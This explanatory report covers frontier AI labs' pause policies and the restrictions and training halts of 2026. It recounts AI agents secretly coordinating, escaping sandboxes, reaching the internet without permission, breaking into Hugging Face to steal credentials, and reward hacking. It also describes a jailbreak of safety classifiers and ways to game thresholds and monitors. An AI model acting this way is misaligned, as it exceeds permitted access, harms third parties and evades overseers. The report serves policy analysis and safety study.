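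Relying on expectations lets a company act before benchmark results confirm them, but makes the decision harder to check. The amendment does not specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included forecasts for future models. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable case for withholding them from the public, but not from a regulator.

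Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. Zinner describes plans to record critical development work, watch for threats from staff and AI systems, test models' alignment more systematically and publish risk reports for outside review. Another plan was to build an internal system that finds ways around the company's safeguards better than all the participants in its bug-bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company completed this for its biological-weapons safeguards on 6 October, five weeks before it declared the threshold met.

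### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy was stricter. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them but could not yet meet the matching safety requirements. The exception was limited to an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe, and Anthropic would have loosened its restrictions only after consulting governments.

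In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception based on competitors' actions. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the promise to pause for lack of adequate safeguards in cases where the company does not have a significant lead over its competitors. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

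Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped and others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research on the strongest models. The company also argued that tests had proved too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. Some of the security its higher levels required was probably beyond any company without state help. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone while competitors were racing ahead.

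Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told the magazine that the change showed safety methods were not keeping up with capabilities. He also worried that moving away from fixed thresholds could let danger build gradually without any single moment that raised the alarm. Another objection is that a promise to pause has to hold up under competition. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this point about a later Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

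Anthropic's argument is strongest when a competitor is close behind and less careful, but it does less to justify leaving the size of a "significant lead" undefined. Anthropic cannot see its rivals' unreleased models, so it has to guess how far ahead it is, and if it guesses that its lead is small, the obligation no longer applies. A fixed minimum lead, such as six months on a named index, would at least let outsiders compare released models and challenge the decision.

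Anthropic still pauses, but at its own discretion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. The essay also announced the delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next training run. Tech Trenches points out that the October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", which largely answers whether investors knew before they bought shares. Outsiders still cannot check when training was originally due to begin. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, so the company also decides whether it has met its own condition for ending the delay.

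Promises to halt were common when Anthropic withdrew its own. Two months earlier, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies and found that nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon's and xAI's policies had conditions for halting deployment only, and Cohere's had neither.

### OpenAI's fivefold threshold and a two-month alternative

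OpenAI's second framework requires the company to stop further development if a model reaches the Critical level, until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Critics have argued that the self-improvement threshold is too permissive to prevent much and too vague to enforce.

The first criticism is largely right about the speed test. If "several months" means six, and progress jumps straight to five times the 2024 pace, OpenAI would make two and a half years' worth of progress before the trigger fired. If the pace instead rose steadily from one to five times the 2024 pace over the year before those six months, OpenAI would make another three years' worth of progress during that year. The alternative test, whether a model is a superhuman research scientist, does not require months of evidence, but a model that passed it might already be able to do the research the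 rule is meant to control.

OpenAI's fivefold figure leads to a halt, while Anthropic's twofold figure, which critics contrast with it, leads to monitoring, security work and reports. A company can reasonably demand stronger evidence before stopping all further development. Having no intermediate speed threshold would be harder to justify, and OpenAI's lower "High" level is based on how much a model helps researchers, not how fast progress is. The comparison is to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

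The second criticism, that nobody can measure the threshold, is partly right, because OpenAI has not defined a generation. It announced o1-preview on 12 September 2024, released the full o1 on 5 December, announced o3 on 20 December and released it on 16 April 2025. But a fivefold acceleration would be easier to detect than a doubling, and even the highest of METR's alternative estimates for Anthropic, 2.9, is well short of fivefold.

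| Start | End | Time taken | One-fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview released | o3 announced | 99 days | 20 days |
| o1-preview released | o3 released | 216 days | 43 days |
| o1 released | o3 announced | 15 days | 3 days |
| o1 released | o3 released | 132 days | 26 days |

Only the last pair comes close to OpenAI's example of four weeks, and that gap is between product launches, whose timing depends on marketing and safety testing as well as research. The framework also does not explain how to recognise equivalent progress in later models. OpenAI could fix this by naming an index and the number of points that would count as equivalent progress.

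OpenAI's rules also allow it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than that developer and conclude, by its own assessment, that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The system card for its GPT-5.5 model describes outside organisations' tests of biological and cyber capabilities, but none of self-improvement.

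The critics instead propose a halt when a model's time horizon on METR's tests passes two months, with an independent body making the decision. They chose two months because a good researcher might need about that long, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference would accept. They admit the number is somewhat arbitrary. Unlike OpenAI's threshold, theirs depends on a model's level of capability rather than the speed of progress, so applying it doesn't require agreement on how fast progress was in 2024.

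Two months of work is about 330 hours. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. If horizons double every four months, a model would reach the threshold about 17 months later, in the second half of 2027. Given the uncertainty in the Mythos estimate, the date could fall between early 2027 and the end of that year. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11 hours, is far below the threshold, but its highest is more than 270 hours, so the model might already have reached the threshold in July 2026, depending on how METR scored cheating.

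The proposed limit is about 20 times the longest horizon that METR's current tasks can reliably measure, so testers would need much longer tasks. If three people each had to complete 30 two-month tasks to establish how long the tasks take, they would need about 30,000 hours in total, or 15 years of one person's working time. Testers could use fewer people or estimate the times, but that would make the threshold less certain.

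An independent judge, rather than OpenAI, could decide whether OpenAI's model had crossed the threshold, but the judge would need guaranteed access and the right to publish its conclusion. METR's work at Anthropic shows why the terms matter. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic abandoned a planned check of how it divided computing between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. METR took no payment, but one member of its team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

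## Restricted releases from April to July 2026

Anthropic and the US government restricted three releases between April and July 2026. None of the restrictions was based on a previously published threshold.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted the restriction | Anthropic's tests of its hacking skill | A reported way round Fable 5's safeguards | The White House's security concerns |
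| Who decided | Anthropic | The Commerce Department | OpenAI, at the White House's request |
| Restriction began | 7 April | 12 June | 26 June |
| General access | 9 June, through Fable 5 | 1 July, Fable 5 only | 9 July |
| Time between | 63 days | 19 days | 13 days |

### Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it would not make the model generally available. The main reason was the model's skill at finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a computer or take control of it. The company's testers were most worried that the model could link such steps into a complete attack, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

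Through *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic let eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in important software, to give defenders a head start. When Anthropic added more partners, it estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people.

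Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to hold back the model. A footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", and the same document concludes that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic used its own judgement to act on a danger outside the policy's thresholds, which concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models and automated research. But nobody outside the company could have predicted the decision from the policy, or held Anthropic to it if managers had decided otherwise.

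The restriction also applied only to outsiders. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's systems. The review was Anthropic's first of this kind, and it missed many problems. Early versions caused a few dozen significant incidents inside the company. In one test, the model was told to try to break out of a sealed-off computer and message the researcher in charge. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them. A trigger that applied only to public release would not have prevented these incidents.

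### Whether Mythos was a jump

The best outside evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. AISI simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next-best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

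The all-or-nothing score probably exaggerates how sudden the first complete attack was compared with the rise from 16 steps to 22. If the steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, raising the success rate on each step from 95.3% to 97.6% would raise the average from 16 completed steps to 22, and the share of complete attacks from about a fifth to nearly half. The steps in the real network varied more in difficulty, since Opus 4.6 never finished, so this may explain only part of the change.

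Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate, since three successes are consistent with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. UK AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unsolved network in 3 of 10. The institute noted that capabilities can jump without a new model release, so a rule that requires tests only at release would miss some gains. In the same round of tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first network in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the original Mythos result. GPT-5.5 was publicly available by June, which suggests that Mythos was at most a few months ahead of its rivals.

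Anthropic looked for a jump in its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It divided the recent rate of improvement by the earlier rate, so a ratio of 1 would mean no change, and tried three models as the turning point. The ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, so whether a trigger set at a doubling of the pace would have fired depended on which model the testers chose. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos precisely, and Anthropic warned that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could change the result.

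UK AISI described Mythos as a step up in a field already improving rapidly, in a summary reproduced in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. That seems about right, though nobody could say precisely how far ahead of the trend Mythos was.

Anthropic's system card supports much of the sceptics' case. In the Firefox test, Mythos had to turn known crashes into working exploits, but the testers had removed the protective layers that surround this code in a real browser. Almost every success relied on the same two bugs. The simulated company network had no active defenders and little monitoring. Outside testers found that the model could not complete an attack on a simulated industrial system or find any new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed environment for running untrusted software). On CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws in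 real open-source software, Mythos scored 83%, against 67% for Opus 4.6, a solid but not extraordinary gain. Anthropic was also selling access to the model, so it had a commercial reason to stress the model's power.

These points are good reasons to doubt that Mythos could break into a well-defended target. They are a weaker argument for releasing it, because many real networks are badly defended. When testers removed the two easy Firefox bugs, Mythos still did better than earlier models. It exploited four different bugs across the two versions of the test, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably.

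Anthropic set no condition for ending the restriction. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported on 9 June that in less than three months the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. That version, Claude Fable 5, shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted users. In the month before Fable 5's launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. Anthropic therefore ended the restriction on this level of capability by improving its safeguards, although it alone judged when they were good enough.

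### The Commerce Department stops Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a US government directive about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

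Some accounts mistakenly give 12 June, the date of this directive, as the release date. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Reports of the suspension's length range from two weeks (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026) to roughly three (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

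The legal basis was export control, which lets the government restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. American rules can treat giving access to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export", which is why the directive applied to people in Anthropic's own offices. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's alert *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes this as the first known use of these powers on a particular frontier model. The alert also warns that a customer's software could break such an order by automatically sending a foreign employee's request to the model. An export rule is therefore a clumsy way to pause an online service, because restricting some users can mean cutting off all of them.

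The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. This jailbreak, or technique for getting round safeguards, amounted to an incident trigger that nobody had defined in advance. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of its concern and that officials had provided evidence only verbally.

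Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was too minor to justify a recall. Fable 5's main protection is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic had made them block many probably harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous. The company said the Amazon technique went no further than this safety margin. It tested eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. It added that regulators would stop practically all new releases if they applied this standard to everyone.

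That last argument is convincing if the standard is preventing every jailbreak, since Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently meet it. The comparison with other models also matters, because withdrawing a model does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government may have worried that a small jailbreak found so soon after launch could lead to a universal one, which opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually, and officials who waited for that would be acting only after the main protection had failed.

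Anthropic said the government should have the power to block a release under a transparent, fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. It said this directive met none of those requirements.

### The terms of Fable 5's return

To return Fable 5 to the market, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the old safeguards alone did not obviously justify keeping the model off the market for 18 days.

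The company also made four commitments to the government:

- earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- prompt reports of serious jailbreaks and misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry

The Next Web reported that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Most of these commitments concern future models and have little to do with the jailbreak that prompted the suspension. In June, the government had not said what Anthropic must do to end the restriction, so the company had to negotiate while its product was off the market.

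Mythos 5 returned first, although it has fewer safeguards. On 26 June the government approved its use by a set of US organisations. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who had access, but would be odd under a rule based on capability or safeguard strength.

Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. The draft does not yet specify how to combine the four scores or what score would justify withdrawing a model. For the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple power grids, Anthropic promises only to start deploying protections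 as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. Axios said this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

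OpenAI agreed and began the preview the next day. The Next Web (2026) reported about 20 partners, each approved by the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to making such a process the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people defending computer networks. The company had accepted the limits as the quickest route to a wider release. The request was not a legal order, but OpenAI had good reason to comply, because the same administration had forced a rival's models off the market less than two weeks earlier.

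OpenAI's own threshold did not require such a limit. Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw Sol's strongest gains in cybersecurity. But in tests on Firefox and on Chromium, the software behind Google Chrome, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit without producing a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its framework. The company acknowledged that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave that uncertainty as a reason for releasing Sol in phases, so it might have staggered the launch in some way even without the request.

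On one exploit benchmark, Sol did about as well as Mythos Preview while producing a third as much text. Eighty days after Anthropic announced that it would withhold a model with this level of skill, a competitor was preparing to sell one. When one company withholds a model, it can give defenders a head start only until another company develops one with similar skill.

In its announcement, OpenAI named no test that Sol had to pass before the preview could end. Quartz (2026) reported that the public release began on 9 July after the administration had approved it. But the day before, a White House official had told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had not given OpenAI a green light, because companies did not need one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, however, had written that his officials worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's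 *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Both companies waited for the government before making their models widely available.

### Executive Order 14409

Meanwhile, the administration was setting up a more formal system. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the Fable 5 directive. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. They must also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, which runs American electronic intelligence, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

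Developers can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. If officials took the full 30 days and partners then had the model for 13 days before the public launch, as with Sol, the launch would come 43 days after officials first got access.

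Participation is voluntary, and the order does not require a developer to delay or change a model that officials consider dangerous. The review ends when its time runs out, even if officials have found a problem. The most immediate benefit may come from a separate clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, that coordinates efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes. Officials could use a covered model to find flaws during the review, and the clearinghouse could help software makers fix them before the model goes on sale.

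The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. But another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so the Commerce Department could use export controls against Fable 5 without contradicting the order. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the arrangement as voluntary in form but backed by substantial government machinery. Developers deciding whether to take part also know that the government can stop a model by other means.

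The 60 days ran out on 1 August, after all three restrictions had ended. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that the scheme will leave gaps if major developers decline to join, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order provides no new money for the work. The benchmark covers only cybersecurity, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not by itself make a model qualify.

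### A secret or a published threshold

The case for a classified benchmark is that developers would find it harder to game. Developers who knew the questions could train a model to fail them while it kept the underlying skill, and those who knew the threshold could aim for a score just below it. If a developer stays below the threshold by actually removing dangerous skills, the rule has achieved its purpose. Secrecy also keeps attackers from learning which weaknesses the government worries about most.

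Keeping the threshold secret may be difficult, however, because a developer that asks whether a model qualifies learns whether that version is above or below it. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and a developer can estimate its own scores from a similar public test. By choosing a version near the middle of the remaining range each time, it could locate the threshold to within a point in seven requests. Real estimates would be rougher, and the NSA could limit the number of requests, but regular participants would still learn roughly where the threshold was, while newcomers and the public would not.

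A published threshold is easier to challenge than a secret one. Anthropic could dispute the action against Fable 5 because it had seen the reported technique and could try it on other models. It could not dispute a result from a classified benchmark in the same way unless officials shared enough of the test. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it does not require them to publish the threshold, the scores or the names of covered models. Without that information, outsiders could not tell whether officials had treated two companies' models alike or had changed the threshold so that a favoured company's model would pass.

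Officials could keep the test questions secret while publishing the kinds of skill they test, the threshold and each model's result. UK AISI's reports on its simulated networks come close to this. They describe the attack and how far each model got, so outsiders can compare models without having the network to practise on. Developers could still aim just below a published threshold, but changing the secret questions regularly would make that harder to do without making the model less skilled.

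## The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic from July to September 2026

On 11 July, two days after OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol generally available, AI agents the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between then and the end of September, OpenAI and Anthropic halted several kinds of work. Much of it was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for success, often while running code or using online tools.

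| Work stopped | What prompted the halt | Start | End | What had to be in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Hugging Face intrusion | 20 July | One workload at a time | New isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face intrusion | July | After two weeks | Stronger research environments, wider monitoring |
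| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run | The intrusion and Astra's hacking skill | By 18 August | 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI: Astra work without the new security controls | Failure to rule out the Critical level | 7 August | One workload at a time | The new controls |
| Anthropic: cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Intrusions during tests | July or August | By 31 August | Real-time blocking, stronger isolation, rules for outside testers |
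| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning | Intrusions during tests | July or August | Mostly by 31 August | Real-time blocking, some manual review |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of frontier models | A research model's internet access | 20 September | 1 October | Escape tests by AI agents, then repairs |

### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

An incident trigger works only if somebody recognises the incident, and OpenAI had more than six weeks of warnings before this one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. On 26 May an agent reached the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the leaders who later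 handled the security response did not know that the agents had built a message board.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team rebuilt the software store, which happened to erase the message board, and cybersecurity tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and had regained access to the internet.

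The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which models try to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Some agents looked for answers elsewhere. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and some private data. No person had told them to attack the company.

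OpenAI therefore had at least three chances to stop: the observations in May, the alert in June and the outage in July. It has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests the old rules were unclear on some of these points.

The new procedure has a much better incident trigger. When a monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, staff would have needed a reason to let the evaluation continue on 27 June, when they could do so because they saw no need to stop it. People still have to act on the alert, which remains a weakness, and OpenAI describes fully automatic shutdown for severe cases as a goal.

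OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company improved the monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the monitor would catch other kinds of behaviour.

Outside investigators checked only part of this history. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the warnings of May and June, when a trigger could have prevented the attack. It also excludes the following week, when the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

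### What OpenAI stopped in July and August

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training. The company also stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case which workloads could resume. It deactivated the internal research model behind most of the intrusion, encrypted it, and closed it to researchers.

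The two-week pause was narrower, covering reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. OpenAI stressed in *Pacing our model development* that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". There was a reasonable case for leaving products on sale, because the agents in July had run with reduced safeguards. In later tests, the standard ChatGPT setup could cut a model's tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

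Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety. OpenAI announced it on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), without giving its start or end dates. If the pause began with the shutdown of 20 July, it ended around 3 August, about two weeks before the announcement. The technology site tbreak, relaying the BBC, nonetheless reported that OpenAI "is pausing" the training. OpenAI's first statement on the intrusion, on 21 July, had mentioned strict controls "at the cost of research velocity" but no pause in training.

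The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. On 26 August OpenAI said it was still using smaller experiments to study the models' behaviour, test the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment (that a model behaves as its developer intends). It restarted the run two days later because, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI did not link the restart to any test score, so outsiders could not tell what result would have kept the run on hold.

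### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra came from a capability assessment. Its Preparedness Framework has two cybersecurity levels that call for special safeguards. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

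- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help
- it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish when someone gives it only a general goal

OpenAI first treated a released model as High in February 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) reports that the company introduced Astra on 2 August by publishing the model's proofs for ten long-standing mathematical problems. On 6 August, after new test results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

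After reaching this conclusion, OpenAI immediately paused all internal Astra activities that did not yet meet its new security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. It required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, whether in training, testing or ordinary internal work. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to the stricter environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so the pause did not delay the research it was meant to support longer than necessary.

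This is a real case of Karnofsky's trigger for capabilities that tests can no longer rule out. OpenAI took another 25 days to decide that Astra had definitely reached Critical. If the framework had required certainty, staff could have run the model under weaker controls during those weeks. The trigger's disadvantage is that the company decides how much doubt is enough. OpenAI published no score at which it could no longer rule out Critical, and another developer with the same results might have called them inconclusive and carried on.

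By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits. OpenAI suspected Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws, on which Astra did much better than Sol. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. The framework's threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI seems to have applied it cautiously.

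In the same announcement, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release, so the framework's rule against developing Critical models without adequate safeguards stopped very little development. The interruption had come from the less certain statement of 7 August.

OpenAI's condition for releasing Astra was that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from people misusing the model or from the model acting without authorisation. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI relies on classifiers and account monitoring to catch much of the rest. To test for unauthorised actions, it gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

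That is a large improvement on the behaviour that led to the July intrusion. The result is weaker evidence about behaviour in general, because OpenAI built the test around an incident it already understood, and Astra may have recognised it as a test. If there were 100 tests, for example, zero attempts would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, which matters because OpenAI runs such agents in very large numbers.

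The release began on 3 September. OpenAI restricted Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first, with a wider group of defenders to follow. It also warned other users that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical, but the internal research model behind the July intrusion had already helped attack a real company, Hugging Face, through previously unknown flaws and without human direction. This resembles the second condition for Critical. Whether the model met that condition depends on whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether a group of agents sharing discoveries counts as one model. A framework could settle such questions sooner by requiring a new capability assessment after every serious incident.

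### Anthropic's halts after its test incidents

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour in its own models. Nine days later, Anthropic reported the three intrusions by Claude described earlier. They had happened during cybersecurity tests run in an outside organisation's environment, which had internet access by mistake. On 4 August, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI test in which the testers had deliberately allowed internet access.

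Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had relied mainly on one defence, setting up the test environment correctly. Before resuming internal tests, it built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape an environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk tests to more strongly isolated environments.

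Outside testers had to accept further conditions. Before each evaluation, they should check that the environment has no unintended connection to the internet and have the model try to escape under close supervision. They should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it. These release conditions are unusually practical because another organisation could check most of them without judging whether the model is safe.

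Anthropic also halted higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to set up real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. By 31 August, most of this training had resumed. Some high-risk environments remained paused until staff could review them by hand, and others until an updated classifier was ready. Anthropic gave no exact dates for the halts and announced the training pause only after most of it was over.

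Anthropic had already made two smaller interventions that year because of problems in training. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of reward hacking, which means earning rewards without properly doing the task. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults and reinstated each one only after staff had fixed it. This gave the freeze a clear release condition, although Anthropic admits that human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed the monitors' warnings and left faulty environments in use.

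A later experiment supports the decision to treat such faults as a safety problem. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations partly modelled on the summer's incidents, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It misbehaved more than the same model did before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. The company does not claim that reward hacking was the only cause of the real incidents.

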